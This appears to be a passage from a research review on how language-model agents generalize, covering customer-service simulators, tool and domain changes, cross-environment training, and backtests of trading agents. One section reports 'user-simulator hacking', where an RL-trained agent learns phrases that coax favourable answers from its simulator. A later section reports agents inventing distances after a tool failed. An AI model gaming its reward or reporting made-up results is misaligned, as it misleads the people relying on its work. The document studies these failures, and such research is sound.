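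The agents' success rates with human users are harder to compare because the agents were different, and Zhou and colleagues covered all the tasks and kept only conversations that GPT-5 judged to be carefully role-played. This filtering will have removed some failures caused by inattentive participants, and so raised their agent's success rate.

Both teams tried to make a simulator more human by changing its prompt, with mixed results. When Seshadri and colleagues told GPT-4o to use polite phrases sparingly, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further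 from people's 6%, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Neither study shows that an agent has overfitted to simulated customers, because people may just be harder to serve. Each team tested only one agent with people, so the results do not show whether agents would rank differently with human customers. To find overfitting, researchers have to train an agent with one customer and test it with another.

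### User-simulator hacking

In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen-32B by reinforcement learning on customer-service tasks, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer and a reward based on the state of the database. They then replaced the simulated customer to check for "user-simulator hacking", in which an agent learns phrases that draw extra hints or favourable answers from one particular simulator. This raises its training reward without making it better at the task.

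The experiment compares two versions of the same customer that differ only in temperature, a setting for how randomly a language model picks its words. If a word has probability p at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to p^(1/T). A word that is half as likely as another at temperature 1 is only (1/2)¹⁰, or about a thousandth, as likely at temperature 0.1. The low-temperature customer therefore gives almost the same reply whenever the agent writes the same thing.

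The agent trained with the low-temperature customer (0.1) learned faster and earned higher rewards than the one trained at temperature 1.0. Zeng and colleagues then tested both on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, at many points during training. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the test customer, the low-temperature agent's score stayed high. With GPT-4.1 as the customer, the same agent's score on shop tasks peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then dropped sharply. The agent trained at temperature 1.0 held steady or kept improving with GPT-4.1, and eventually overtook the low-temperature agent.

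This is better evidence of overfitting than a single low score with GPT-4.1 would be. GPT-4.1 may simulate a more difficult customer, but it was equally difficult throughout training, so difficulty cannot explain why the agent got worse. The agent still did well with DeepSeek-V3.2, so it had not lost its general ability. However, the curves do not show which phrases the agent had learned to use, and the decline was clearest in one of the benchmark's domains.

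The finding also affects how to read the main result in *LOGIGEN*, where a model's score on τ²-bench rose from 40.7% to 79.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and that test, so the score shows how the agent performs with a simulator it trained with. Training used temperature 1.0, which should limit overfitting to that simulator. For many of the competing agents in the same table, GPT-4.1 played the customer.

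### Training with a more realistic customer

A higher temperature makes a simulator less predictable but no more like a person. Researchers have tried other remedies, but they have tested most of them only on other simulators.

In *MIMESIS*, an October 2026 paper from Meta, Phan, Huynh and colleagues trained a language model to play the user. It learned from human conversations and from people's own accounts of why they had written each message. The team then used reinforcement learning to teach it 13 awkward habits of real users, such as changing the requirements halfway or not answering a question properly. They froze this simulator and trained one agent with it and, for comparison, another with GPT-5.5 as the user.

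The test covered eight environments, three of which neither agent had trained in, and nine user models that were new to both. The agent trained with GPT-5.5 averaged 26.10, and the one trained with the MIMESIS simulator averaged 29.54. The MIMESIS-trained agent did better with all nine users, by 1.46 to 4.55 points. In a third version, another model read the simulated user's private reasoning after each reply and wrote a short note on what the agent could have done better. Training on these notes raised the average to 31.09, and the finished agent works without them.

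Nine wins out of nine is weaker evidence than it seems. The same trained agents took part in every comparison, so an unusually good or bad training run would affect all of them. All nine users were also simulated. Phan and colleagues report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 63.6% of the time on τ-bench with people and 82.4% to 84.4% with three leading models as customers. But Zhou and colleagues measured exactly 63.6% with GPT-5.2. If the figure comes from the latter study, the comparison mixes two agents, and some of the gap reflects GPT-5.5's greater ability.

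### Customers who leave things out

Real customers often omit a detail the agent needs. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imitated this by giving each sentence in the simulated customer's replies a 20% or 40% chance of being replaced with the word "inaudible". The customer's goals and knowledge stayed the same, and the customer did not know anything was missing. The table gives success rates for Qwen3.5-4B on the shop tasks of τ²-bench and on ToolWOZ, a benchmark of restaurant, hotel and train bookings.

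| Training method and customer | ToolWOZ, complete replies | ToolWOZ, 40% masked | τ²-bench, complete replies | τ²-bench, 40% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, complete replies | 85.5% | 74.6% | 53.9% | 41.2% |
| Standard, 40% masked | 85.9% | 74.8% | 47.1% | 39.2% |
| STAGPO, complete replies | 88.1% | 80.8% | – | – |
| STAGPO, 40% masked | 87.1% | 81.5% | 51.0% | 42.7% |

With standard reinforcement learning, training on incomplete replies barely helped. On ToolWOZ, masking lowers the score of the agent trained on complete replies by 10.9 points. An agent trained on masked replies scores only 0.2 points higher under masking. By the same split used earlier for wet and dry apples, the other 10.7 points of the drop seem to come from the task being harder.

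Some of them are avoidable, though, because a different training method, STAGPO, recovered more than half. Before each action, the agent writes down what the task requires, what is still missing and how it is trying to get it. The training algorithm runs each task several times and compares moments when the agent had written similar notes. If asking for the date led to success from that point and repeating a failed search did not, asking gets more credit, whereas standard training gives every turn the same credit, including the useless ones.

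The gain seems to come from better learning in general, since STAGPO did almost as well under masking when trained only on complete replies (80.8% against 81.5%). On ToolWOZ, simply warning agents that replies might be incomplete made them ask five times as often after a masked reply, but changed their success rate by less than two points in either direction.

The STAGPO results for this model on ToolWOZ come from single training runs, and three runs of one configuration differed by as much as 6.1 points. On τ²-bench, STAGPO beat the best alternative by only one point. Bao and colleagues point out that the agent can see where a sentence is missing, whereas a person who forgets to mention a date leaves no visible gap. No people took part in the tests.

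### A remedy tested on people

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested their remedy on people. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, with different simulated users. One was a language model prompted to act as a user, and another was the same model further trained on messages people had written to chatbots. Two other language models judged the conversations and supplied the reward.

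Then 283 people wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with the help of two assistants at once, and chose the better reply at each turn. The first three rows of the table give the judges' scores out of 100 for conversations with simulated users. The last row shows how often people chose each assistant over the original.

| Tested with | Original assistant | Trained with role-playing model | Trained with model of human messages |
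|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Model of human messages | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second model of human messages, new to all | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |
| People | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

People preferred the assistant trained with the model of human messages to the original assistant. They also chose it over the assistant trained with the role-playing model 57.3% of the time. Training with the role-playing model raised the assistant's score with that model by 20 points but brought no measurable benefit with people.

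Suh and colleagues suggest that tests with unfamiliar simulators can serve as a practical stand-in for tests with people. Their results only partly support this. Tests with the simulators ranked the two trained assistants in the same order as people did. But the assistant trained with the role-playing model also gained 12 points with both models of human messages, which it had not encountered in training, while people noticed no improvement. One likely reason is that the judges that produced these scores also supplied the training reward, so the assistant may have learned to write what those judges score highly. On another benchmark with different judges, it beat the original assistant in only 55.4% of comparisons.

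Gains like the few points *MIMESIS* reports with unfamiliar simulators could therefore disappear with human users, although the reward in that work came from the tasks. The study of 283 people does not show whether this happens with customer-service agents, because it used a small model on writing tasks without tools. Running the same test on customer-service agents would mean training them with different simulated customers and then having people bring them τ-bench tasks.

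## Changing the tools, interfaces and domains of software agents

A customer-service agent depends on its software as well as its customers. It calls each tool by name, fills in the arguments in a fixed format, and gets back a result or an error message. A web agent reads pages and clicks buttons. A company may rename a tool, redesign a page or require dates in a new format without changing the task, and an agent that relied on the old arrangement may then fail.

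Tool calls also have lasting effects. Once an agent cancels an order, trying to cancel it again produces an error, because the first call changed the order's status in the database. In a Markov decision process, the database contents are part of the state, and the dynamics are the rules that determine whether a call succeeds, what it changes and what it returns to the agent.

### Four gaps between tests and real use

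In *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that developers of language-model agents are rediscovering a problem that roboticists have studied for years. They sort the differences between testing and real use into four gaps, each with a counterpart in robotics.

| Gap | Robot | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Real camera images are noisier than simulated ones | The user makes typos or writes in another language |
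| Action | Motors respond late or imprecisely | Two tools have the same name or nearly the same function |
| Transition | Real friction differs from the simulator's | A tool times out or returns an incomplete reply |
| Reward | The simulator's score omits part of the real goal | The benchmark ignores fees and waiting time |

In their main example, an observation gap, a user writes in Chinese and the agent picks the right tool but fills in a value, such as a city name, in Chinese. The tool accepts only English, so the call fails even though the agent understood the request. The error rates below come from an earlier study of multilingual tool calling.

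| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |

Every model made more errors in Chinese than in Igbo, although models have far more Chinese text to learn from, so poor knowledge of the language is unlikely to be the main cause. The tasks themselves also don't seem to be much harder, because *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (Chauhan, Butler and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary training on correct examples removed much of this kind of error.

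Tool descriptions can also mix languages. In *SEATauBench* (2026), agents' average success rate fell from 68% when all the tool descriptions were in English to 55% when they were in a mix of five languages. Most of the drop came with the first added language.

### How large each gap is

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured all four gaps with 21 models, 199 short tasks and 22 kinds of change. Typos and rewording lowered scores by less than 5 percentage points. Duplicate or very similar tools usually lowered them by 10 to 20 points, an error after the first tool call by about 30, and misleading tool names and descriptions by about 40. Larger models were not reliably more robust. For example, runtime errors lowered the score of the 8-billion-parameter version of LoopTool by 29.6 points and that of the 32-billion-parameter version by 39.6.

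The category labels can mislead here too. *AgentRobustBench* counts misleading names and descriptions as a reward gap, although they change only the text the agent reads and not the scoring rule. Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, found that changes to tool outputs, which they group with observation, hurt performance the most. The observation gap in *AgentRobustBench* is small, but that category covers only typos and rewording, and error messages are counted under transitions, so the two results don't conflict.

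The 30-point loss from errors may also overstate the problem. After an error, an agent gets full credit for calling the correct tool again and none for stopping. But one of the six errors is an access denial, and a second call to a real service would often fail for the same reason, so an agent that stops and tells the user may be behaving sensibly.

Zhou and colleagues then applied domain randomization to a 3-billion-parameter model. They trained it on tasks with typos, duplicate tools and misleading descriptions, but left out runtime errors. The drop in performance from runtime errors still shrank, from 31.5 points to 23.1. The model gave up without making another call in about 240 tests, compared with 380 for a version trained on ordinary tasks, but its wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462. It had apparently learned to keep trying, which helped even with a type of error that was not in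 its training.

### OpenAgent: two ways of training, four kinds of change

How an agent learns from its training tasks may matter more than how varied those tasks are. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared two training methods in a setting they call OpenAgent, starting from the same language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained one agent by supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate recorded solutions, and the other by reinforcement learning, with a reward mainly for correct final answers.

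The agents answered questions about places in Beijing. Each of the twelve tools did one small step, such as finding a place's name from its phone number or its coordinates from its name, so answering a question often took several calls. The team replaced the real names and phone numbers with random ones to prevent the model from answering from memory. The 6,050 training tasks and 880 test tasks used separate sets of places.

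The table gives accuracy at the end of training. Where the team changed one tool at a time, the accuracy is an average over three tools.

| Kind of change | Example | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Query | Reworded or vaguer request | 78.3% | 74.8% |
| Query | Request surrounded by irrelevant text | 75.2% | 61.0% |
| Tools | Tool name replaced by a synonym | 78.5% | 90.3% |
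| Tools | Tool name replaced by a random code | 65.2% | 86.0% |
| Tools | Familiar name now belongs to a useless tool | 49.8% | 68.7% |
| Tools | Order in which tools must be called reversed | 39.7% | 43.6% |
| Interaction | Results in a different format | 82.2% | 90.5% |
| Interaction | Tool returns nothing | 55.2% | 62.5% |
| Interaction | Error message names a replacement tool | 57.3% | 89.1% |
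| Domain | Medical facilities instead of general places | 59.2% | 87.8% |

The clearest difference is in how the agents use error messages. More informative messages made almost no difference to the supervised agent, which scored 57.7% when the distance tool returned nothing, 58.8% when it reported an error, and 58.1% when the error message also named a working replacement. About 28% of the tasks involve distances, so a fall of 24 points from 82.3% means the agent failed nearly all of them. The reinforcement-trained agent's score rose from 69.2% to 72.7% and then to 88.9% as the message became more helpful, which shows that the tasks were still possible.

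This difference may come from the training data as much as from the learning method. The recorded solutions contained only successful calls, whereas the reinforcement-trained agent received error codes when its calls failed. Lv and colleagues tested this by adding altered recordings to the supervised training, with renamed tools, unexpected replies and errors that the agent could not get around. In one test, a familiar tool for ticket prices was useless and another tool had replaced it. Training on the altered recordings reduced the supervised agent's drop in score on this test from 50% of its ordinary score to 4%.

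Reinforcement learning did not protect against every change. Rewording the request lowered the reinforcement-learning agent's score by 16.6 points, and adding irrelevant text lowered it by 30.3. The supervised agent lost 4.0 and 7.0 points and scored higher in both tests. Both agents also did badly when the tools' dependencies were reversed. For example, a tool that found a phone number from coordinates was replaced by one that found coordinates from a phone number. The agents often kept to the old order even though the new tool descriptions stated the change.

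Neither agent was good at recognizing impossible tasks. When the distance tool failed and had no replacement, the supervised agent gave a precise distance as if the call had worked. In one case, the reinforcement-trained agent acknowledged that the tool was unavailable, then answered with an assumed distance of 10,000 metres. Every training task had a solution, so training never required either agent to refuse. After training on the altered recordings, the supervised agent's refusal rate rose from 0.2% to 99.6%, though this training had included the same kind of failure.

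Lv and colleagues write that robustness declines as training goes on, but their figures only partly support this. In the test that gave familiar names to useless tools, the agent trained with reinforcement learning kept 89% of its ordinary score after 40 training steps and 75% after 280. Over the same period, its accuracy on the changed tasks rose from 48% to 69%. The gap widened because the ordinary score rose faster, so the later version was still the better one to use with changed tools. The supervised agent kept a larger share of its ordinary score at step 800 than at step 200.

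The change of domain is relatively mild, because each of the twelve geography tools has one medical counterpart that does the same job. The agent can therefore solve the new tasks with the same sequence of calls. The high score shows that the reinforcement-trained agent coped with new vocabulary, but not that it could learn a different kind of work.

The team also replaced the simulated distance tool with a live service from the Chinese map company Amap and retrained both kinds of agent. The same patterns appeared, so they don't depend on the artificial distances in the original tests.

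### Training in one environment and testing in others

Two studies from early 2026 made larger changes by training agents with reinforcement learning in one text-based environment and testing them in others with different goals, observations and actions. On the scale of hold-outs described earlier, this is close to holding out whole domains.

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used five environments: WebShop (buying products online), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (making items from recipes), ALFWorld (household chores) and BabyAI (a grid world). The table shows Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average scores before training and after training in each environment.

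| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, training raised the score by 41.5 points in the training environment and by 3.4 points in the others. The agents generalized much better within a single environment. Training the same model only on WebShop's easier tasks raised its score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

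One plausible explanation for some of the transfer between environments is that SearchQA taught the agent to search for a few key details instead of pasting in the whole request, which is also useful on WebShop. The largest fall was on WebShop after training on BabyAI, where the score dropped from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues suggest that the agent came to depend on BabyAI's list of valid actions, which WebShop doesn't provide. But when a smaller 3-billion-parameter model trained on the same BabyAI tasks, its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4, so dependence on the list can't be the whole explanation unless only the larger model developed it.

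In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that scores in other environments mostly fell. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. They repeated each 150-step training run three times. The untrained model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so they gave it some preliminary training to make a fall there measurable. The table shows success rates for the version that began with supervised training on recordings from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld.

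| Reinforcement learning on | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

Scores in the training environment rose by an average of 36.3 points, while all twelve scores outside it fell, by an average of 4.4 points. Only the three Sokoban scores measure performance in an environment entirely new to the agent. The other nine partly measure how much the agent forgot from its preliminary training.

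Preliminary training may help explain why the two studies disagree. In Xi and colleagues' study, training on ALFWorld raised the 7-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 34.3. In another version of the experiment in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, the agent first had 20 steps of reinforcement learning on WebShop, and training on ALFWorld then cut its WebShop score from 34.4% to 15.2%. An agent already trained on WebShop has more skill at that task to lose. The studies also used different language models, so the preliminary training is only one possible cause.

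Liu and colleagues looked for properties of a training environment that help agents keep their other abilities. Agents trained on Sokoban and SciWorld kept more of them than agents trained on ALFWorld, even though Sokoban is an abstract puzzle and ALFWorld imitates a real home. The team attributes this to the longer state descriptions and more demanding planning in Sokoban and SciWorld. With only four environments, many other properties could produce the same ranking.

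They tested the first of these explanations by adding irrelevant details to the descriptions in half of the training episodes, much as domain randomization varies a robot's surroundings. For an agent trained on WebShop, this raised success from 17.0% to 25.8% on ALFWorld, from 9.0% to 11.8% on Sokoban, and from 13.8% to 15.5% on SciWorld. Across both versions of the agent, 11 of the 15 scores outside the training environment rose. Details unrelated to the test environments make for a cleaner experiment. If an ALFWorld room contained a monitor showing a WebShop page, as has been suggested, an agent trained there would already have seen part of the WebShop test.

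### What mixing environments can do

Both studies found, using different tests, that an agent keeps its ability in an environment better if its training includes that environment. Xi and colleagues trained some agents on all five environments at once and others on one environment after another. The final scores were similar, and in most cases the agents forgot little. For example, an agent trained on WebShop and then TextCraft scored 82.5 on TextCraft, while its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3.

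*Paying Less Generalization Tax* used the mixture in supervised training before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on Sokoban then cut the agent's WebShop success rate by 11% of its starting value, compared with 56% for the agent trained without the mixture. The mixture had the opposite effect on Sokoban, which it did not include. After reinforcement learning on WebShop, the agent with the mixture lost 36% of its starting success rate on Sokoban, while the agent without it gained 2%.

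Neither study shows that mixing reliably helps in environments left out of the mixture. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, an agent trained on TextCraft alone scored 38.3 on WebShop, and adding BabyAI reduced this to 23.0. Training order also mattered, as agents trained on BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher on TextCraft than agents trained in the opposite order. A developer who knows where an agent will work can add those environments to its training, but these results are little help in choosing a mixture when the environments are unknown.

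### Tuning the program around the model

Developers can also improve an agent without retraining its model by changing the harness, which here means the model's instructions, its tools and the code that controls each step. *AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) automates this work and includes several precautions against overfitting.

They divide the tasks into training, development and test sets. In each round, the agent attempts a small batch of training tasks. A coding agent reads the records of the failures, looks for their causes and edits the harness, but has no access to the scoring code or the benchmark's data. If the edited harness does better on the same batch, the system tries it on the development tasks. The system then runs the harness with the highest development score once on the test tasks. Its development score is likely to be inflated because choosing the highest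 score favors lucky results, so only the separate test gives a fair estimate of the gain.

The test-set success rate rose by 9.0 percentage points on GAIA2, a benchmark of digital-assistant tasks, and by 9.6 and 10.0 points on two benchmarks of programming and command-line work. These gains are much larger than those in AgentSWE, where coding agents improved other agents' success on unseen cases by 1.8 points, although the tasks and models differ.

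In each benchmark, the test tasks came from the same collection as the training tasks, so the results show that the edits also helped on new tasks of a familiar kind, but not how well a tuned harness would perform with unfamiliar tools or after a change as large as moving from a shop to a laboratory.

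## Testing trading agents across market regimes

A trading agent can do well one year and badly the next with the same tools, instructions and task, because the market changes. Developers can write new tools or web pages for a test, but they can't produce new market years, so they mostly test trading agents on past ones.

### A simulator made of past prices

The agents in this section are language models that receive prices, news and a list of their current holdings, and respond with orders to buy or sell. The usual test is a backtest, a simulator that replays past prices, fills the agent's orders at those prices and adds up the gains and losses.

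The recording contains only one history. A new seed gives CoinRun a new level, but nobody can draw a second version of 2008.

Recorded prices also don't react to the agent, much like the replayed cars in driving tests. This matters little for small orders in heavily traded shares, but a large order would move the real price. Some backtests charge extra for large orders, which makes the cost more realistic but leaves later prices unchanged.

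The agent may also remember from its training how prices moved during the test period. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. The rank correlation between its answers and the real movements was 0.69. For periods after the model's training text ends, the correlation was 0.25, which was not clearly different from zero. The memory did not visibly help the model trade, since its forecasts were no better when it saw the companies' real names, but another agent might make more use of what it remembers.

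A backtest can also leak future information if it dates news too imprecisely. Wang tested a simple rule of buying a stock after good company news and betting against it after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when the backtest matched headlines to prices by calendar date, but lost 0.067% per trade when each headline appeared only at its publication time and the rule traded at the next market opening. Many companies publish their results in the evening, so the first version traded at a closing price set before the news came out.

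Wang checks a backtest for such leaks by replaying the agent's recorded orders on copies of the market in which everything after a chosen day is random. If anything the agent saw up to that day changes, future information has leaked. The check caught all 48 planted leaks when the chosen days were days when the agent made decisions, but it missed 12 when they were at fixed points in the record.

### Regimes and tests by period

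A market regime is a period in which prices behave broadly alike, such as a long rise or a crash. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) labels each calendar year by the return of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. A year is a bull market if the index gains at least 20%, a bear market if it loses at least 20%, and sideways otherwise.

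Any such rule is partly arbitrary. Wang treats 2022 as a bear market, but the 20% rule would classify it as sideways because SPY, a fund that tracks the index, lost 18.6% that year. The rule would also classify 2020 as sideways because SPY gained 17.2%, even though it lost a third of its value in 23 trading days that spring.

The standard way to hold out market data is a walk-forward test:

1. Tune the agent on data up to a certain date.
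2. Freeze it and let it trade the following period.
3. Move the date forward and repeat.
4. Report the results of the test periods only.

In their main test, Li and colleagues tune agents on up to two years of data and then test them on later one-year periods. Holding out randomly chosen days would be a much weaker test, because the agent could be tuned on the days just before and after each test day, which usually belong to the same regime.

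A walk-forward test does not fully work for a language model because the model's training text may describe the test period, no matter what data the developer holds back. One remedy is to test only on dates after the training cutoff. But *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a lower score after the cutoff does not prove that the earlier score came from memory, because the market has also changed.

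Live trading avoids the problem of leaked prices and news, since the future hasn't happened yet. But each day happens only once, so a model released next year can't be tested live on the same days as today's models.

### High scores from short tests

Many published results come from a single short period. Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems*, reviewed systems in which several language models divide the work of trading. The reported Sharpe ratios for one of them, TradingAgents, ranged from 5.60 to 8.21.

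The Sharpe ratio measures return relative to risk. It is

SR = (average return − return on cash) / standard deviation of returns.

A strategy's annual Sharpe ratio is its daily Sharpe ratio multiplied by √252, because there are about 252 trading days in a year. If a strategy beats cash by 0.05% a day on average and its daily returns have a standard deviation of 1%, its annual Sharpe ratio is about 0.8. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly 1/√(years of data).

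TradingAgents' scores come from trading Apple, Alphabet and Amazon shares from January to March 2024, which Nguyen and Pham describe as a bullish period. With a quarter of a year of data, the standard error is about 2, so even a Sharpe ratio of 5.60 is nearly three standard errors above zero. A favourable market, which the standard error does not account for, is therefore a more likely explanation than day-to-day luck. Xu and colleagues cite a later reproduction on five stocks over a whole year that had a Sharpe ratio of 0.43 before trading costs and 0.22 after.

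FinMem, an agent that keeps a layered memory of past events, earned 23% on Microsoft shares in its original six-month test but lost 22% in an eight-month test reported in a paper about a competing agent, FinCon. Li and colleagues copied the loss from that paper. Nguyen and Pham wrongly describe it as the result of a re-evaluation by Li and colleagues under controlled conditions.

The two extra months cannot explain the reversal, although Li and colleagues attribute it to them. An account that went from 123% of its starting value to 78% would have fallen by 37%, but the largest fall reported for the whole eight-month test is 29%, so the two results must come from different runs. A market crash doesn't explain the reversal either, because Microsoft shares rose more over the eight months (33%) than over the six (21%).

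When Li and colleagues reran FinMem over the original six months, it lost 7.1% with GPT-4o-mini and gained 12.8% with GPT-4o. The case is good evidence that FinMem's returns depend heavily on how it is run, but it provides little evidence about how the agent performs across market regimes.

Better testing is still uncommon. In *Agentic Trading*, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) counted 80 systems whose trades had been tested against market outcomes. Of these, 50 reported a chronological data split and 47 reported trading costs. Of the 18 studies that Xu and colleagues examined in detail, only four or six gave separate results for at least two regimes (the paper's text and table differ), and none corrected its results for the number of strategies tried. FinMem's developers, for example, chose the risk setting with the highest return in the test period.

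### The probability of backtest overfitting

Picking the best of many noisy results inflates the winner's score, as with the hundred equal agents earlier. Finance has two standard corrections for this, both published in 2014 by David Bailey, Marcos López de Prado and others. The probability of backtest overfitting estimates how often the strategy that looks best on some of the data turns out worse than the median strategy on the rest. The calculation has five steps:

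1. Collect the returns of every strategy tried, over the same dates, and cut the record into an even number of equal blocks, often 16.
2. Select half of the blocks and find the strategy that did best on them.
3. Record that strategy's rank on the other half.
4. Repeat for every possible choice of half the blocks. With 16 blocks there are 12,870.
5. Count the share of cases in which the winner ranked below the median.

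Suppose four strategies have the following returns, in percent, in four blocks. (Real calculations usually compare Sharpe ratios instead of returns.)

| Strategy | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | −5 | −3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | −4 | −2 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

There are six ways to choose two blocks out of four.

| Blocks used to choose | Winner | Winner's rank on the other two |
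|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | 4th |
| 1 and 3 | A | 3rd |
| 1 and 4 | A | 4th |
| 2 and 3 | B | 2nd |
| 2 and 4 | C | 4th |
| 3 and 4 | C | 4th |

For example, A did best on blocks 1 and 3 but earned only 1% on blocks 2 and 4, where C earned 3% and B earned 2%.

The winner ranks below the median in five of the six cases, so the probability of backtest overfitting is 83%. Strategy A has the highest total return but earned all of it in the first half of the record. A developer who picks the past winner here will usually pick a strategy that suited only part of the record.

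### The deflated Sharpe ratio

The other correction compares the winner's Sharpe ratio with the best one that luck alone would be expected to produce. For N trials whose Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of s, that threshold is

SR₀ = s · [(1 − γ) · z(1 − 1/N) + γ · z(1 − 1/(N·e))].

Here γ ≈ 0.577 and e ≈ 2.718 are constants, and z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The threshold rises with the number of trials and with how much their results vary. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then approximately

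DSR = Φ((SR − SR₀) · √years),

where Φ converts a number of standard errors into a probability. The full formula also adjusts for lopsided returns and for unusually frequent extreme ones.

In *What survives honest evaluation?* (Gencay, August 2026), GPT-4.1 proposed 100 trading strategies, and the system recorded all 102 strategies it tested. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 over five years.

1. With N = 102, the two z values are 2.33 and 2.69, and the bracket equals 2.54.
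2. Gencay reports a threshold of 1.21, which implies that s was about 0.48.
3. The winner is 1.69 − 1.21 = 0.48 above the threshold. Multiplied by √5, this is 1.07 standard errors.
4. Φ(1.07) = 0.86, which is below the usual requirement of 0.95.

If this had been the only strategy tried, the threshold would have been zero and the result about 0.9999. The threshold would have risen to about 1.84, above this strategy's score, if it had been the best of 10,000 equally varied strategies.

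The correction depends on an accurate count of trials. Xu and colleagues give the example of four prompts combined with three memory settings, with each combination run five times. A developer who picks the combination with the best average chooses among 12 candidates, but one who picks the best single run chooses among 60. Variants of one prompt tend to trade alike, so the number of independent trials may be lower than the number of runs. Gencay's system avoids undercounting by making the agent build strategies only through tools that record every test.

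### What survived when the agent's trials counted

Gencay had an agent search for strategies on earlier years of data, then tested the chosen strategies on later, held-out years. For US stocks, the search used 2017 to 2021 and the test used 2022 to 2025. For 39 funds covering shares, bonds, currencies and commodities, the search used 2007 to 2016 and the test used 2017 to 2025.

| Market and strategy | Sharpe ratio, search years | Sharpe ratio, held-out years | Return, held-out years |
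|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks: GPT-4.1's best | 1.69 | 0.18 | +4.7% |
| Stocks: Claude Sonnet 5's best | 0.44 | −0.33 | −29% |
| Stocks: hold all equally | 1.15 | 0.60 | +40.8% |
| Funds: agent's best | 0.37 | −0.23 | −21% |
| Funds: follow past trends | 0.42 | 0.49 | +55% |
| Funds: random weights | −0.57 | 0.55 | +23% |
| Funds: hold all 39 equally | 0.33 | 0.71 | +108% |
| SPY, over the funds' years | 0.42 | 0.85 | +249% |

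Only two entries passed Gencay's final test, which requires the 95% interval for the held-out Sharpe ratio to lie above zero. One simply held SPY and the other held all 39 funds equally, so neither used a model to make trading decisions. Both reliably made money in the held-out years, but those years included a long rise in share prices, so the result does not show that they would make money in every regime.

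The two corrections can give conflicting results. For GPT-4.1's stock search, the probability of backtest overfitting was only 1%, yet the winner's Sharpe ratio fell from 1.69 to 0.18. Most of the other candidates lost money, so the winner could keep a high rank even as its own performance fell. For the funds, the probability was 80%, and the agent's winner later lost money.

Failing the corrections does not prove that a strategy is worthless. In five shorter searches, GPT-4.1 kept arriving at the same type of strategy, and all five winning strategies earned 26% to 33% in the held-out years, although their deflated Sharpe ratios were only 0.15 to 0.29. Their performance did not collapse in those years, but it showed little sign of skill, because their held-out Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70 were about the same as for holding all the stocks equally.

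Neither correction detects leaked information. Gencay deliberately included a strategy that used the next day's return. Its Sharpe ratio was 35 in the search years and 52 in the held-out years, and its deflated Sharpe ratio was 1.00, the maximum. The restricted tools stop agents from using such data, but they can't remove what a model memorized in training. Any such memory should have helped the agents, so their poor results are more convincing.

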